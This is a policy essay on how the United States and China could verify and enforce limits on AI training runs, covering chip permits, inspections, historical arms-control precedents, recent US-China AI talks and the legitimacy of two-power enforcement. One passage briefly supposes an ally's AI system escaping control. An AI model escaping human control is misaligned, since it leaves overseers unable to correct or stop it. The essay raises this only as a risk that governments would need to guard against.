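| Devices that read traffic between chips | Evidence that the chips ran the declared job | Some versions would fit existing chips; engineers still have to design and test them |
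| Power meters and other sensors | A check that declared jobs account for all the chip time | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Security features inside the chips | The most precise record of all | Needs years of work and perhaps new chips |

The three methods that could start now all depend on people. They would probably work better in the United States, where engineers change jobs often and talk to journalists, than in China, where an informant would risk prison or worse. The US government might therefore insist on the technical methods, none of which is finished.

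In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that can estimate a chip's location from how long signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The software would help inspectors find chips but not learn what the chips were computing.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, objects in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that these evaluators could not tell Beijing whether an American laboratory was continuing in secret. Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which steps each would pause if those signs appeared. Such a rule would be harder to check than a chip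 count, because inspectors would have to understand how a company does its research.

### Checking without stealing secrets

Missile inspectors had to learn how many warheads a missile carried without learning how the warheads worked. Under New START, the host country put covers over the warheads, and the inspectors counted the bumps. A state hosting a chemical weapons inspection may similarly cover equipment and switch off computer screens.

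AI companies have more to fear from inspectors than Soviet missile bases did, because an inspector could not leave a base with a missile, but someone who copied a model's weights would have the model itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Part III* of their study of secure AI chips that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

One solution is to have a machine check the secrets and report only whether the rules were kept. During training, the company would regularly save a copy of the model and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of it, which identifies the file without revealing its contents. The inspectors would pick a stretch of the training at random. A small, sealed cluster of chips, guarded by both countries, would repeat that stretch from one saved copy to the next and report whether the fingerprints matched. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre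 that both sides trust this much "a tall order". Baker and colleagues think a small one would be enough, but nobody has built one.

Each side would also suspect the other of hiding a back door in the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make its own version of the security processor, and that a device should lock itself if the two versions disagreed. They also suggest testing a random one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. If someone had tampered with 10,000, still a modest cluster, the chance would be above 99.99%. The testers would also have to recognise the tampering.

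### Chips that need another country's approval

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can report it but can't stop it. One way to stop it is to use chips that work only while they have a current permit, which a government signs with a secret digital key. The effect of these permits depends on which governments have to sign them.

If a chip needs a permit from only one of several great powers, it stops only when all of them refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest this version as a protection against abuse. But the United States could always approve American chips, and China could always approve Chinese ones, so the permits would restrain only everyone else. If the United States and China must both sign, each can switch off the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They don't expect governments to use the switch regularly,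 but it would give the country that was behind a way to make the leading country slow down or share its technology.

Such a switch would make a breakout much less attractive if the permits expired quickly. With 30-day permits, a state with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations before its chips stopped. That is well below the loosest ceiling but 130 times the strictest. The permits would have to expire within about five hours to keep that cluster below the strictest ceiling.

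With short permits, a broken cable, a software bug or a hacker could shut down the AI services of hospitals and banks across a continent in an afternoon, and the affected government might mistake the outage for the start of a war. Longer permits for chips that serve the public, and much shorter ones for the few clusters wired for training, would reduce this danger.

Governments would also be tempted to use a remote off switch for AI chips for purposes other than enforcing AI limits, just as Washington has used chip licences and Beijing has used rare earths. During a crisis over Taiwan, each side would expect the other to turn off its data centres and might want to act first. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a way to track them or shut them down. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. China would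 be very unlikely to accept such a switch unless it got the same power over American chips, since it objected when it only suspected that one existed.

Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips. If the accused is one of them, it could veto action against itself. A better arrangement might be to give one key each to the United States, China and a panel of other states, and to require any two keys to keep a chip running. Neither power could then shut down the other's chips without the panel's agreement, or keep its own running if the other power and the panel both refused. Both powers would put enormous pressure on the panel's members, and each would have to trust outsiders with a large part of its economy.

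The chips could instead enforce fixed rules, such as by blocking training above a ceiling unless all parties sign a change. No government could then leave the agreement overnight. But if one side secretly found a way around the lock, it could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on inspection alone would probably be more stable, because a state that caught the other cheating could respond at once.

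A switch can't control a chip that doesn't have one. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a secure add-on in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But millions of chips are already in use, and owners would not bring in any they had hidden. A country could also make its own chips without a switch. This would take years and give others time to notice, because no country can yet make the most advanced chips entirely by itself. China's efforts to build a complete chip industry would shorten that time.

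Permits could help with chips that disappear. A government that had diverted 5,000 chips to a secret site could claim that thieves stole them, and inspectors might never prove otherwise. If the missing chips lost their permits, it would matter much less who had them.

### Data centres in third countries

The two powers could also put their largest training clusters somewhere that neither controls. In a partial precedent, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal. If an American cluster were in Switzerland, the Swiss could cut off its electricity after a breach of the agreement, and Washington would have to attack a neutral country to get the cluster back. A power that broke the agreement would have to start with whatever chips it still had at home.

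The host would need the courage to resist pressure from both powers. The United States could threaten Swiss banks with sanctions, and China could threaten Swiss exports, to keep its own cluster running or have the other's shut down. Each power could instead host some of the other's chips, but either could then seize them in a crisis. Neither arrangement looks likely while Washington is trying to keep the largest data centres at home, and both would be useless if a government kept enough chips in its own country to cheat.

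### Warning time and reassurance

Inspections are useful even if no government is willing to punish a great power, because they give its rival time to react. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the American test for a treaty is whether the government can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat.

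For AI, that time depends mostly on what a state could do on the day it expelled the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s already wired for training, it could reach the strictest ceiling in under six hours and the laxest in nearly eight months. More inspectors would not change those figures. The Iran deal lengthened that time mainly by removing equipment and material. An AI agreement could do the same by breaking up large clusters, which would then take weeks to rewire for training.

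The expulsion would itself be a warning. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do with nuclear weapons. The other great power could then put its forces on alert, prepare sabotage or, at greater risk to everyone, restart its own programme.

Inspections can reassure each government that its rival is not racing. This matters a great deal if both would prefer to stop but each fears stopping alone. The reassurance mostly concerns the present, though. Beijing can learn from an inspection report what American data centres did last month, but not what the next president will do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe this problem for American promises not to use powerful AI to destroy other states. Leaders change, and a penalty for breaking the promise that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country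 about to become far stronger than everyone else. They have more hope for measures that make the promise difficult or impossible to break, though these are hard to design.

Aarne and Petrie estimate how much reassurance two rivals would need. They assume that each values winning the race at about 1.5 times the existing balance of power and that whoever cheats first has at most a 75% chance of winning. A 10% risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both in the agreement. In a simplified version, the existing balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth nothing. With a 75% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.125 if there is no risk of catastrophe, and that risk would have to exceed 11% to make cheating unattractive. If early warning let the other side respond quickly enough to cut the cheat's chance of winning to 60%, cheating would be worth only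 0.9, and even a leader who saw no danger in AI would do better to comply.

A leader who valued winning at 3 would still cheat at those odds unless the risk of catastrophe was above 44%. Inspectors could warn the other side about such a leader, but they could not reassure the leader enough to prevent the cheating.

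## Joint control by the United States and China

Inspections could show the United States and China that neither was racing ahead in secret, but a third country might then overtake them both. Two governments that had halted their own companies would want to halt everyone else's, and they could do that most easily together. This would be a condominium, or joint rule by two or more great powers over a matter that concerns all states. The term used to refer to jointly ruled territory, such as the New Hebrides, a group of Pacific islands that Britain and France ran until 1980 with two police forces and a joint court.

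Under joint control of AI, the United States and China would have to discipline both third states, for instance by closing a forbidden data centre in a small country, and each other. The draft treaty would give its two-member Executive Council wide powers to discipline third states but almost none to discipline its own members. Earlier attempts at joint rule by great powers had much the same weakness.

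### The Concert of Europe

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly to keep the peace in Europe, and they admitted France in 1818. Historians call the system the Concert of Europe. It had no charter, staff or voting rules. When a crisis came up, ministers or ambassadors met and tried to agree on what to do.

They were often effective against small states. In 1821 the Austrian army put down a revolution in Naples with Russian and Prussian approval. In 1830 Belgium revolted against Dutch rule, and the five powers decided at a conference in London that it would become independent and neutral. The Dutch king invaded anyway in 1831. A French army drove his troops back, and the following year it besieged the Dutch garrison in Antwerp while British and French ships blockaded the Dutch coast. The Netherlands accepted the settlement in 1839.

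The five powers did not fight each other for almost forty years, and at least once they restrained one of their own. In 1840 France backed the ruler of Egypt, Muhammad Ali, who had taken Syria from the Ottoman sultan. The other four agreed to force him out, and British and Austrian ships bombarded his ports. The French government threatened war, then backed down. Under joint control by the United States and China, there would be no majority that could act against either country.

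The Concert decayed because its members wanted different things from it. Austria, Prussia and Russia wanted to crush revolutions wherever they broke out, whereas Britain disliked interfering in other countries' governments and stopped attending the congresses after 1822. In 1853 Russia occupied Ottoman provinces on the Danube, the other four failed to negotiate a settlement, and Britain and France went to war with Russia the next year. Between 1859 and 1871 France, Austria and Prussia fought each other over Italy and Germany, and the Concert did little to stop them.

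The peace treaty of 1856 limited the arms of a great power by forbidding Russia and the Ottoman Empire to keep war fleets on the Black Sea. In October 1870, while Prussia was defeating France, Russia announced that it would no longer obey the ban. The powers met in London and agreed to lift it, while declaring that no state could free itself from a treaty without the others' consent. They could still coerce small states, however. In 1886 five great powers blockaded Greece until it stopped preparing for war with the Ottomans.

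### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed rules that would have bound the great powers themselves. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment.

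Baruch himself had added the part about punishment and the veto to a plan from a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. In the group's report, an international authority would run the plants, so a state that wanted a bomb would first have to seize them, which would give other governments warning and time to react. Acheson thought Baruch's addition would make a Soviet refusal certain and achieve nothing, because punishing a great power meant war whatever the treaty said.

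Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would stay. The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. Countries friendly to the United States had a comfortable majority in the UN, so Moscow expected decisions to go against it if it gave up the veto. Foreign inspectors would see inside a closed and badly damaged country. The United States would also keep its bombs during a transition of uncertain length, while the Soviet Union would have to stop trying to build one. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began a series of atomic tests at Bikini Atoll.

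In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, which never came, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even without its veto clause. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and probably would not have given it up on any terms the US Senate would accept. But the clause gave him an easy reason to refuse. A better reason was that the United States, which was ahead, offered to give up its advantage last, and the Soviet Union did not trust it to do so. China would have similar doubts about a treaty that let American companies keep their most advanced systems while controls came into force.

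### Keeping nuclear weapons from other states

Washington and Moscow cooperated much better when the rules applied to other countries. In the mid-1960s their main disagreement was about West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO nuclear fleet with German crew members, and the Soviet Union feared this would bring German leaders close to having a bomb. The Johnson administration dropped the idea. In August 1967 American and Soviet diplomats, who jointly chaired the disarmament talks in Geneva, submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

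Other states won some changes, including a promise in Article VI that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The article includes no deadline, inspections or penalty. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968, when the treaty opened for signature, to more than 60,000 in 1986.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 led the superpowers to cooperate again. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. From 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters met privately in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. This group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, included France, which had not signed the NPT. Under American pressure, France gave up plans to supply plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and later to Pakistan.

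In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the report, and Western governments pressed South Africa until it abandoned the site. This was a partial success, since South Africa went on to build six bombs in secret. American and Soviet officials kept meeting on non-proliferation through most of the 1980s, including the early years of the decade, when they agreed on little else.

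The United States and the Soviet Union did much of the work of enforcing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) separately, each restraining its own allies. The United States stopped nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and the Soviet Union made its East European allies send back spent reactor fuel. Neither had to give up much that it valued, since the treaty let both keep building warheads. An AI limit would forbid something that neither the United States nor China yet has and that both may want. The history of the NPT is therefore good evidence that the two could restrain other countries, but very weak evidence that they would accept such a limit themselves.

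### Bull and Simpson on great-power rule

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, described both tasks in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that great powers can contribute to international order by preserving a balance of power, controlling crises and limiting wars among themselves. They can also use their superior strength to direct other states, by acting alone in their own regions, respecting each other's spheres of influence, or acting jointly. In *The Great Irresponsibles?* (1980), Bull criticised the United States and the Soviet Union for failing in these duties.

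In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the legal scholar Gerry Simpson calls the formal version of this arrangement "legalised hegemony" and traces it from the Vienna settlement of 1815 to the UN Charter. Under it, a small group of powerful states holds special legal privileges that weaker states recognise, and the group's members treat each other as roughly equal. This equality helps explain why great powers discipline each other so badly, since a state that had to obey the others' judgement would lose the equal status that membership was supposed to give it.

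Bull also thought that great powers should avoid spelling out their special position too fully, because other states would resist a formal hierarchy. He thought they should instead give the next rank of powers a share in the system and meet some demands for change. A treaty that named the United States and China as the world's AI authorities would go against this advice.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

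American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The China Focus student essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) calls the Lima statement brief and non-binding but takes it as a model for further agreements.

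President Trump and Xi then agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that some former American officials supported the idea because they thought Washington would learn about Chinese advances and weaknesses. The Chinese government also had aims that had little to do with AI safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judges that it wanted to prolong the trade truce, head off new tariffs and export controls, and encourage Washington to restrain Taiwan.

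The two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI again in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). During the visit, the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published the American text in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese one in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two governments' accounts differ slightly on the September agreement and more on what their leaders agreed in Shenzhen two months later.

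| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military AI, Shenzhen, November | Humans should always take part in military decisions | No separate understanding; AI in general should stay under human control |

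The American name, "super intelligence" dialogue, is misleading because the dialogue is not specifically about the systems that MIRI wants to ban. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither government has defined which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese list also includes a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

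US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding on military AI on television the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as calling it "very important". The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only Xi's general call for human control and for closer coordination on safety risks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Human involvement could arguably include an officer approving a computer's list of targets after glancing at it for a few seconds.

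The dialogue may not have met since September. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention a session, and neither government appears to have announced one by the end of November.

None of these agreements limits training runs, allows inspections, sets penalties, gives either government any say over the other's AI companies, or covers third states. A modest channel can come before a broader agreement, as when the United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the NPT. But Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries value AI as a means of global competition, which makes it very hard for them to take strong action together.

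On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin issued the joint declaration that included their promise of nuclear talks. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. They agreed that state officials' immunity from foreign and international courts is of "paramount importance" and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, complains that nearly all the declaration's commitments protect the signatories from accountability, promise more fuel or repeat an old vow. Great powers agree much more easily to reject outside judgment than on how to judge each other.

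### Protecting clients

China Focus gives one reason to think joint control of AI might be manageable. The essay counts only about two dozen frontier AI organisations in the two countries, most with close links to the state, so the two governments could deal with the head of each one individually. That would make a rule easier to apply at home. Applying it abroad would be harder, because each government would have friendly countries it did not want to punish.

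As under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could block a penalty against a state it protected. In the earlier deterrence example, the small state was deterred from any breach worth less than 7.2. If a patron blocked half of the expected punishments, that threshold would fall to 3.6.

China gave Pakistan a nuclear bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s, according to American intelligence. The United States knew a good deal about Pakistan's nuclear programme but kept sending aid until 1990, largely because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

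The Nuclear Suppliers Group later relaxed its rules for partners of both the United States and China. In 2008 the Bush administration persuaded it to exempt India from the ban on sales to countries without full inspections. China, which had joined in 2004, then went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an older contract covered them. The group, which decides by consensus, did nothing to stop the sale.

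Disputes over client states can also damage relations between the partners. In June 1973 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to consult urgently whenever a dispute risked nuclear war. That October, as Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army, Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce a ceasefire together and hinted that he might otherwise send his own. The United States refused and put its forces on a worldwide alert. A similar dispute could arise if China accused an American ally of hiding a data centre and proposed a joint raid.

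The best hope is that the United States and China would each restrain their own allies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons because neither wanted a nuclear-armed West Germany or South Korea dragging it into a war. An ally's AI system could also threaten the United States or China if it escaped control. If either government saw the system only as a useful product from a friendly country, it would be more likely to tolerate it.

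### Taiwan, elections and a changing balance

China has repeatedly suspended cooperation with the United States over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended talks on climate change and drugs. In July 2024 it halted arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. At the Shenzhen meeting where Xi called for coordination on AI risks, he also urged Washington to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Beijing could offer to maintain joint control of AI in return for fewer arms sales, and a future American president might consider that too large a concession.

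A crisis over Taiwan would also be a hard test for the incident channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. If an AI system caused a blackout during a blockade of Taiwan, each government would have good reason to suspect an attack, and the channel would help only if the other government answered.

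American politics makes any agreement less secure. Reuters reports that Trump went to Shenzhen after the Republicans lost control of Congress, and that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment". A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate. In 1979 President Carter signed an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, then asked the Senate to put it aside after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. A president can make a weaker executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can end it just as easily.

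In February 2026 the US delegation to an AI summit in India promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A deal with China alone would fit that position better than a UN agency would, though probably not if it put Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Xi does not face elections, but his government has made technological self-reliance a national goal and could hardly present permanent second place in AI as a success.

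The two powers would have to agree on whether the limits would preserve the American lead. If both accepted the same ceiling on training, the United States would give up more of its present advantage, because it has far more computing power. Freezing both countries' chips at current levels would deny China the chance to catch up. The United States, Britain and Japan faced a similar problem with battleships in 1922 and settled on a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. The treaty limited their navies for over a decade, but Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

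The balance of power in AI could shift faster than the naval balance did. Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 vary so widely that a government agreeing to a fixed ratio today would not know how much it was giving up. Whichever side later became stronger would want better terms. Regular renegotiation would help, but each round would give either country a chance to withdraw.

### Russia and the other nuclear states

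The United States and the Soviet Union have tried before to make rules for other nuclear states. In 1963 they and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France, which already had the bomb, and China, which was about to test one, refused to sign. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. China denounced the test ban as an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. Russia, France or India could make a similar complaint about an American and Chinese monopoly on AI.

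Russia would be the hardest of them to handle. Its AI industry is weak, so it would lose less from a general halt, but a halt run by Washington and Beijing would formally make it a junior power, and its government cares greatly about equal rank. The Shenzhen summit gave Putin that rank, although Reuters notes that Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's.

If the partners left Russia out, it could veto any Security Council resolution backing their regime, protect states that broke the rules, and try to steal the partners' models. As with North Korea, the partners would have to rely on keeping chips out of the country, which would depend mostly on China's willingness to stop its traders from reselling them there. The Chinese government would have to treat Russia, its closest great-power partner, as a suspected violator on Washington's behalf. It might do that if it feared superintelligence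 enough, but it has refused to cut Russia off over the war in Ukraine.

The partners could instead offer Russia a seat. The victors of 1815 admitted France within three years, which gave it a reason to support the settlement. A third member could also break ties between Washington and Beijing. But if Russia would join only with a veto, the council would have three states it could not discipline instead of two, and Britain, France and India would ask why they had been left out.

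## Whether a treaty enforced only against the weak is legitimate

Other states would join Britain, France and India in objecting to joint control. About 190 states would have to obey limits that the United States and China could enforce on everyone except each other, and many would call the arrangement illegitimate. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and penalize breaking them, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right.

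Even a government that cares only about results needs other governments to see the treaty as legitimate. Stopping a forbidden project in a small country takes help from customs officers in neighbouring states, banks that freeze accounts and chip makers that turn down orders. Governments that thought the treaty was a fraud would arrange this help slowly or not at all.

### The objection, premise by premise

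The case against such a treaty runs roughly as follows:

1. A treaty's rules bind every state that joins.
2. Other states will enforce these rules only against members too weak to resist.
3. The members strong enough to resist run the most dangerous projects.
4. A state has good reason to accept an authority only if that authority applies its rules to everyone and can do the job it exists to do.
5. Weak states therefore have no good reason to accept this treaty's authority, though they may obey out of fear.

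The claim that enforcement would be selective is close to the truth, although a great power might still lose some trust abroad. The claim about danger is also hard to dispute. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else.

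Most of the argument is about the fourth premise. Buchanan and Keohane say that accepting an authority means having a "content-independent" reason to follow its rules, a reason to comply whatever one thinks of the particular rule. A small state has a good reason not to build a system that might kill its own citizens, with or without a treaty. That reason survives the objection, which is about why the state should give up its chips on the council's word when its own scientists think the project is safe.

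### Unequal rules and unequal enforcement

A treaty can give states different rules, or give them the same rule and enforce it on only some of them.

| Treaty | Same main rule for all? | Who can escape enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No, five states may keep nuclear weapons | Mainly those five and their friends |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | No, only industrial countries had to meet emission targets | Any country willing to withdraw, as Canada did |
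| UN Charter's ban on aggression | Yes | The five permanent members and states they protect |
| MIRI's draft superintelligence agreement | Yes, one ceiling on training | The United States, China and states they protect |

Different rules for different states can be fair. The Kyoto Protocol put the heavier burden on rich countries because they had caused most of the warming. The Non-Proliferation Treaty instead favors five states that were already strong, by exempting them from its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons.

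A rule that binds every state equally has one advantage for weak states, even if nobody can enforce it on strong ones. Owning nuclear weapons does not put the United States in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its critics have to rely on a vaguely worded promise to negotiate disarmament. An American training run above a common ceiling would clearly break the rule, and every other government could say so. The disadvantage is that enforcing the rule only against weak states is hypocritical. If police fine only poor drivers for speeding, the speed limit may still be a good rule, but those drivers have a fair complaint.

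### How defenders of the treaty could reply

Buchanan and Keohane point out that weak states often have little choice about joining, which undercuts the argument that a treaty is legitimate because every member agreed to its terms. A country that stays out of the World Trade Organization can hardly take part in the world economy, so joining is barely voluntary. Control over access to AI chips may give the United States and China similar leverage over weak states. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a draft American letter in August 2026 warned 35 countries that had signed American-led AI statements that they could not also join China's rival framework.

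The freedom to stay outside a treaty would normally make unequal terms easier to defend. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory that legitimacy comes from fair agreements between states. Lefkowitz considers it an advantage of the theory that states have some moral discretion over whether to enter these agreements. An AI limit can't allow much discretion, because one outsider could build the forbidden system. Under the MIRI draft, a state that had left the treaty could still face an attack for trying to build it.

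Another reply is that enforcing a good rule on some states is better than enforcing it on none. Whether that is true depends on what the exempt states do. Suppose unrestricted development carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and each country contributes to that risk in proportion to its computing power. A small state would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gives up 2 by obeying the limit. If the limit stops everyone except the two leaders, which have 90% of the computing power, the risk falls from 10% to 9%. That reduction is worth 1 to the small state, so it would be better off without the treaty. If the two leaders also stop, the risk falls to zero and the benefit rises to 10, far more than the 2 the small state gives up.

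Partial enforcement makes sense for weak states mainly if it leads the great powers to restrain themselves. It might, since neither leading power wants to halt while a third country catches up. If the great powers carried on anyway, the treaty would protect their lead and leave nine-tenths of the danger in place.

A third defence is that nobody has a right to expose the whole world to a serious risk of death, so others may stop a dangerous project with or without a treaty, even if their own conduct is no better. A drunk man who takes another drunk man's car keys is a hypocrite, but he has still prevented an accident. This argument is persuasive when a project is close to producing something uncontrollable. It is much weaker against an Indonesian university that wants to train a model slightly above 10^24 FLOP, when American companies passed that level years ago. The ceiling is set low to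 leave a wide margin of safety, and a state can reasonably refuse to stay under it if others don't.

Finally, defenders could argue that great powers have a special responsibility. Only great powers can carry out most enforcement, and Bull thought they could justify their privileges by keeping order. That supports giving the United States and China a large part in running inspections, but it doesn't explain why either should be free to obstruct an inspection of itself. If anything, special responsibility means that the states with the most computing power should accept the closest scrutiny, because they can do the most harm.

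### Buchanan and Keohane's standards

Buchanan and Keohane propose three tests of a global institution's legitimacy, all easier to meet than full justice. They don't require every state to consent, since that would let tyrannies block valuable institutions. They also don't require global democracy, because the conditions for it don't exist.

An institution is minimally morally acceptable if it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security and subsistence. Cutting off a data centre's supply of chips would easily meet this standard. A long embargo like the one that impoverished Iraqis in the 1990s might fail it, and repeated strikes that killed civilians would fail it. A two-power regime could meet the standard if it kept its penalties narrow.

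An institution has comparative benefit if it provides something states could not otherwise get and no feasible alternative would do much better. Joint control would clearly beat an uncontrolled race if both powers kept the limits. Whether it beats a larger council is harder to judge. MIRI's earlier fifteen-member design would treat small states better, but Washington and Beijing could make it infeasible by refusing to join. It would be odd if they could then cite that infeasibility as proof that their own version was legitimate.

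The two-power regime does worst on institutional integrity. An institution fails this test if its conduct departs grossly from its own procedures or goals, or if its procedures predictably defeat those goals. Buchanan and Keohane's examples include the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s systematically relaxed enforcement for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons, and the Security Council, if its voting rules prevent it from stopping mass atrocities. The MIRI draft aims to prevent superintelligence everywhere, but its council can't act against the two countries most likely to build it.

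The three tests are not absolute. Buchanan and Keohane would count an institution without integrity as legitimate if it gave important protection to basic rights and the alternatives were worse. They also look for the resources and political will to correct its faults. A two-power regime that had halted both countries' most dangerous projects could qualify for this exception for a time, as an emergency measure that its founders were working to improve.

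Outsiders would need a way to check that claim. Buchanan and Keohane argue that accountability requires standards, information, and people who can penalize an institution that falls short. It also matters who those people are. The World Bank, for example, was long accountable mainly to its largest donors. Under the MIRI draft, the inspectors' raw evidence would go to Washington and Beijing, and other members would have no vote. Buchanan and Keohane compare such secrecy to a used-car seller's refusal to let a mechanic look at the car, which would lead a sensible buyer to assume the worst.

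They also presume that an institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights to be legitimate. Only one of the two council members is a democracy, and India, Brazil and Japan would have no vote.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived more than half a century of similar complaints. States without nuclear weapons agreed never to get them. In return, the treaty recognized their right to peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV and promised disarmament talks in Article VI.

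In a July 1996 advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice unanimously found that states must conclude nuclear disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. Advisory opinions are not binding. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, brought claims against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The Court dismissed those three cases in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them.

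The nuclear powers can say in their defence that the world's stockpile has fallen by about four-fifths since 1986, almost entirely through American and Russian cuts. But all five are modernising their forces, China is expanding its arsenal quickly, and no treaty now limits any of them.

Frustrated governments wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for it, the Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. It took effect in 2021, and more than 70 states had joined by 2025. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, and the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join.

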